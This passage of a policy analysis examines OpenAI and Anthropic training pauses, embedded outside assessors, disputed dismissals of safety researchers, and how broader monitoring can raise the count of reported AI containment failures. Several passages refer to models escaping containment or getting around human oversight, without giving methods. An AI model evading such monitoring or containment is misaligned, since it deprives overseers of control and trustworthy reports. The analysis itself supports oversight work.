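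By the second pause, OpenAI was also under more pressure from its staff and the public. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", and other employees had resigned. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Altman had agreed. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met Trump at the White House, so it may have wanted to look responsible, but its safety concerns may still have been sincere.

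Competition would also have eased if the leaders expected one another to slow down. Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff in September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). An agreement would have been difficult to reach, but even the hope of one could have reduced the loss from pausing. In the testing model, halving the loss from delay adds about seven weeks of testing with no change in state protection. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action by developers with government measures to change their incentives, which suggests that OpenAI still did not trust the industry to slow down on its own.

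Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training may have cost the company less than usual if it could use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and froze some of its training after reviewing containment failures involving its models. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had more to lose from a scandal and could face legal trouble if it misled investors about its risks. These pressures would encourage care and openness even if its hopes of government help stayed the same.

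### What assessors inside the companies can see

In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors see much more of their work. An embedded assessor can read internal risk estimates and learn which tests the company skipped and which releases it cancelled.

| Assessors | Where they work | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six METR staff | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
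| Anthropic's other evaluators | Anthropic | Less than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI set out its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates METR's power, because a regulator can punish a bank that ignores its examiners, while METR can only publish what it finds. Warnings alone had no effect on the German banks in Dam and Koetter's study.

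METR's first findings show what access can add. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration, which a reader of the report could not have worked out without internal data.

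The finding matters for safety because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's review shows that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, but it does not show why. Anthropic may have done so because it wanted to avoid stricter rules, or because the speed of research is hard to measure.

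Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's estimate for themselves.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

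The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with them. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets even from a trusted evaluator. But if other employees concluded that talking to assessors was dangerous, they would tell assessors less, whatever OpenAI intended. OpenAI's agreement to let METR and three other groups work inside the company the following month may have reassured some employees.

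The dismissals are therefore weak evidence about how carefully OpenAI tests its models, but more direct evidence about how likely outsiders are to hear about a failure.

### Why reported failures may rise

The number of reported failures depends on how closely people look for them. Suppose a developer has 40 containment failures in the three months before October, and outsiders learn about a quarter of them. In the next three months it has only 30, but assessors and better monitoring reveal 60% of them. The public count rises from 10 to 18, although the developer has become safer.

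OpenAI began to improve its detection before the assessors arrived. Until August, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. It then extended monitoring to all such runs for its more capable models. By November it was monitoring every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Under the earlier system, the failure that led to the September pause might have attracted less attention or none.

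An investigator could try to correct for this by dividing the number of observed failures by the share of runs that the company monitored. In the example, if the company monitored a quarter of runs before October, this gives 10/0.25 = 40 failures. But the method works only if the monitored runs were typical. If the company monitored its riskiest runs first, the true total may have been 25, in which case failures rose to 30 after October.

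A better approach would be to run the new monitoring software on records saved before October, so that the same detector examines both periods. Any remaining difference would be better evidence about the models and safeguards. Developers could do this themselves if they kept complete records, and an embedded assessor could check the results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed failures. Comparisons between companies would need the same care, because a developer that has disclosed none may have safer models or weaker monitoring.

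### Internal records that could reveal motive

Even a perfect count of failures would not show why a developer took too little care. Three kinds of internal records would provide more direct evidence of the reason.

A risk memo would be close to proof of moral hazard if managers estimated in it how much of a disaster's cost the government would cover and used that figure to justify a shorter test. A memo that discussed only a rival's launch date would suggest competition instead. A lack of memos would prove little, because executives can discuss a government rescue without writing anything down, possibly on their lawyers' advice.

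Records of release decisions would also help if they included the reasons and any rejected options. The files on GPT-5.6 could be especially useful because OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request. They might show which tests OpenAI had thought sufficient for a general release and what it expected to happen if it refused. An investigator could then compare its decisions before and after 12 June on dangers that the government was not checking, such as biological weapons. If OpenAI became more cautious only about hacking, that would suggest it was responding to the new rules or to the break-in. A broader change in what it expected to lose would be a more likely explanation if it became more cautious about every catastrophic danger.

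Safety budgets could show whether a company changed its priorities when its protection changed, but total spending and timing affect how to interpret them. If a developer raises its yearly safety spending from $200 million to $300 million while its total spending doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion, it spends 50% more on safety, but safety's share of the budget falls from 10% to 7.5%. In a yearly budget, Anthropic's doubling of its safeguards staff would look like a response to the June withdrawal, but monthly figures would show that the doubling came first.

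California's SB 53 does not require developers to publish any of these records. Developers must follow a published safety framework and disclose what their models can do and how they reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines such risks by a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from public-records requests. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to managers or the authorities. Just Security notes that regulators cannot use the law to halt a release.

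The law's coverage of work inside a company is also limited in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and EU law, applies the company's process to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Such a document could show how OpenAI assesses a danger, but not whether its managers expected the government to pay for the resulting harm.

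METR's staff at Anthropic have the best chance of seeing records about motive, but access like an ordinary employee's may not be enough, because employees rarely see board papers or legal advice. At OpenAI, the chance depends on the scope each assessor has agreed. An assessor who studies how a model behaves would have little reason to ask for a finance memo. Both companies could also redact some of what an assessor found, and a memo about an expected rescue would be at least as sensitive as the research data that Anthropic withheld. A court or a congressional committee could demand such records without the company's consent. The Center for American Progress has urged Congress to hold hearings on the June interventions, and Congress could ask for the records there.
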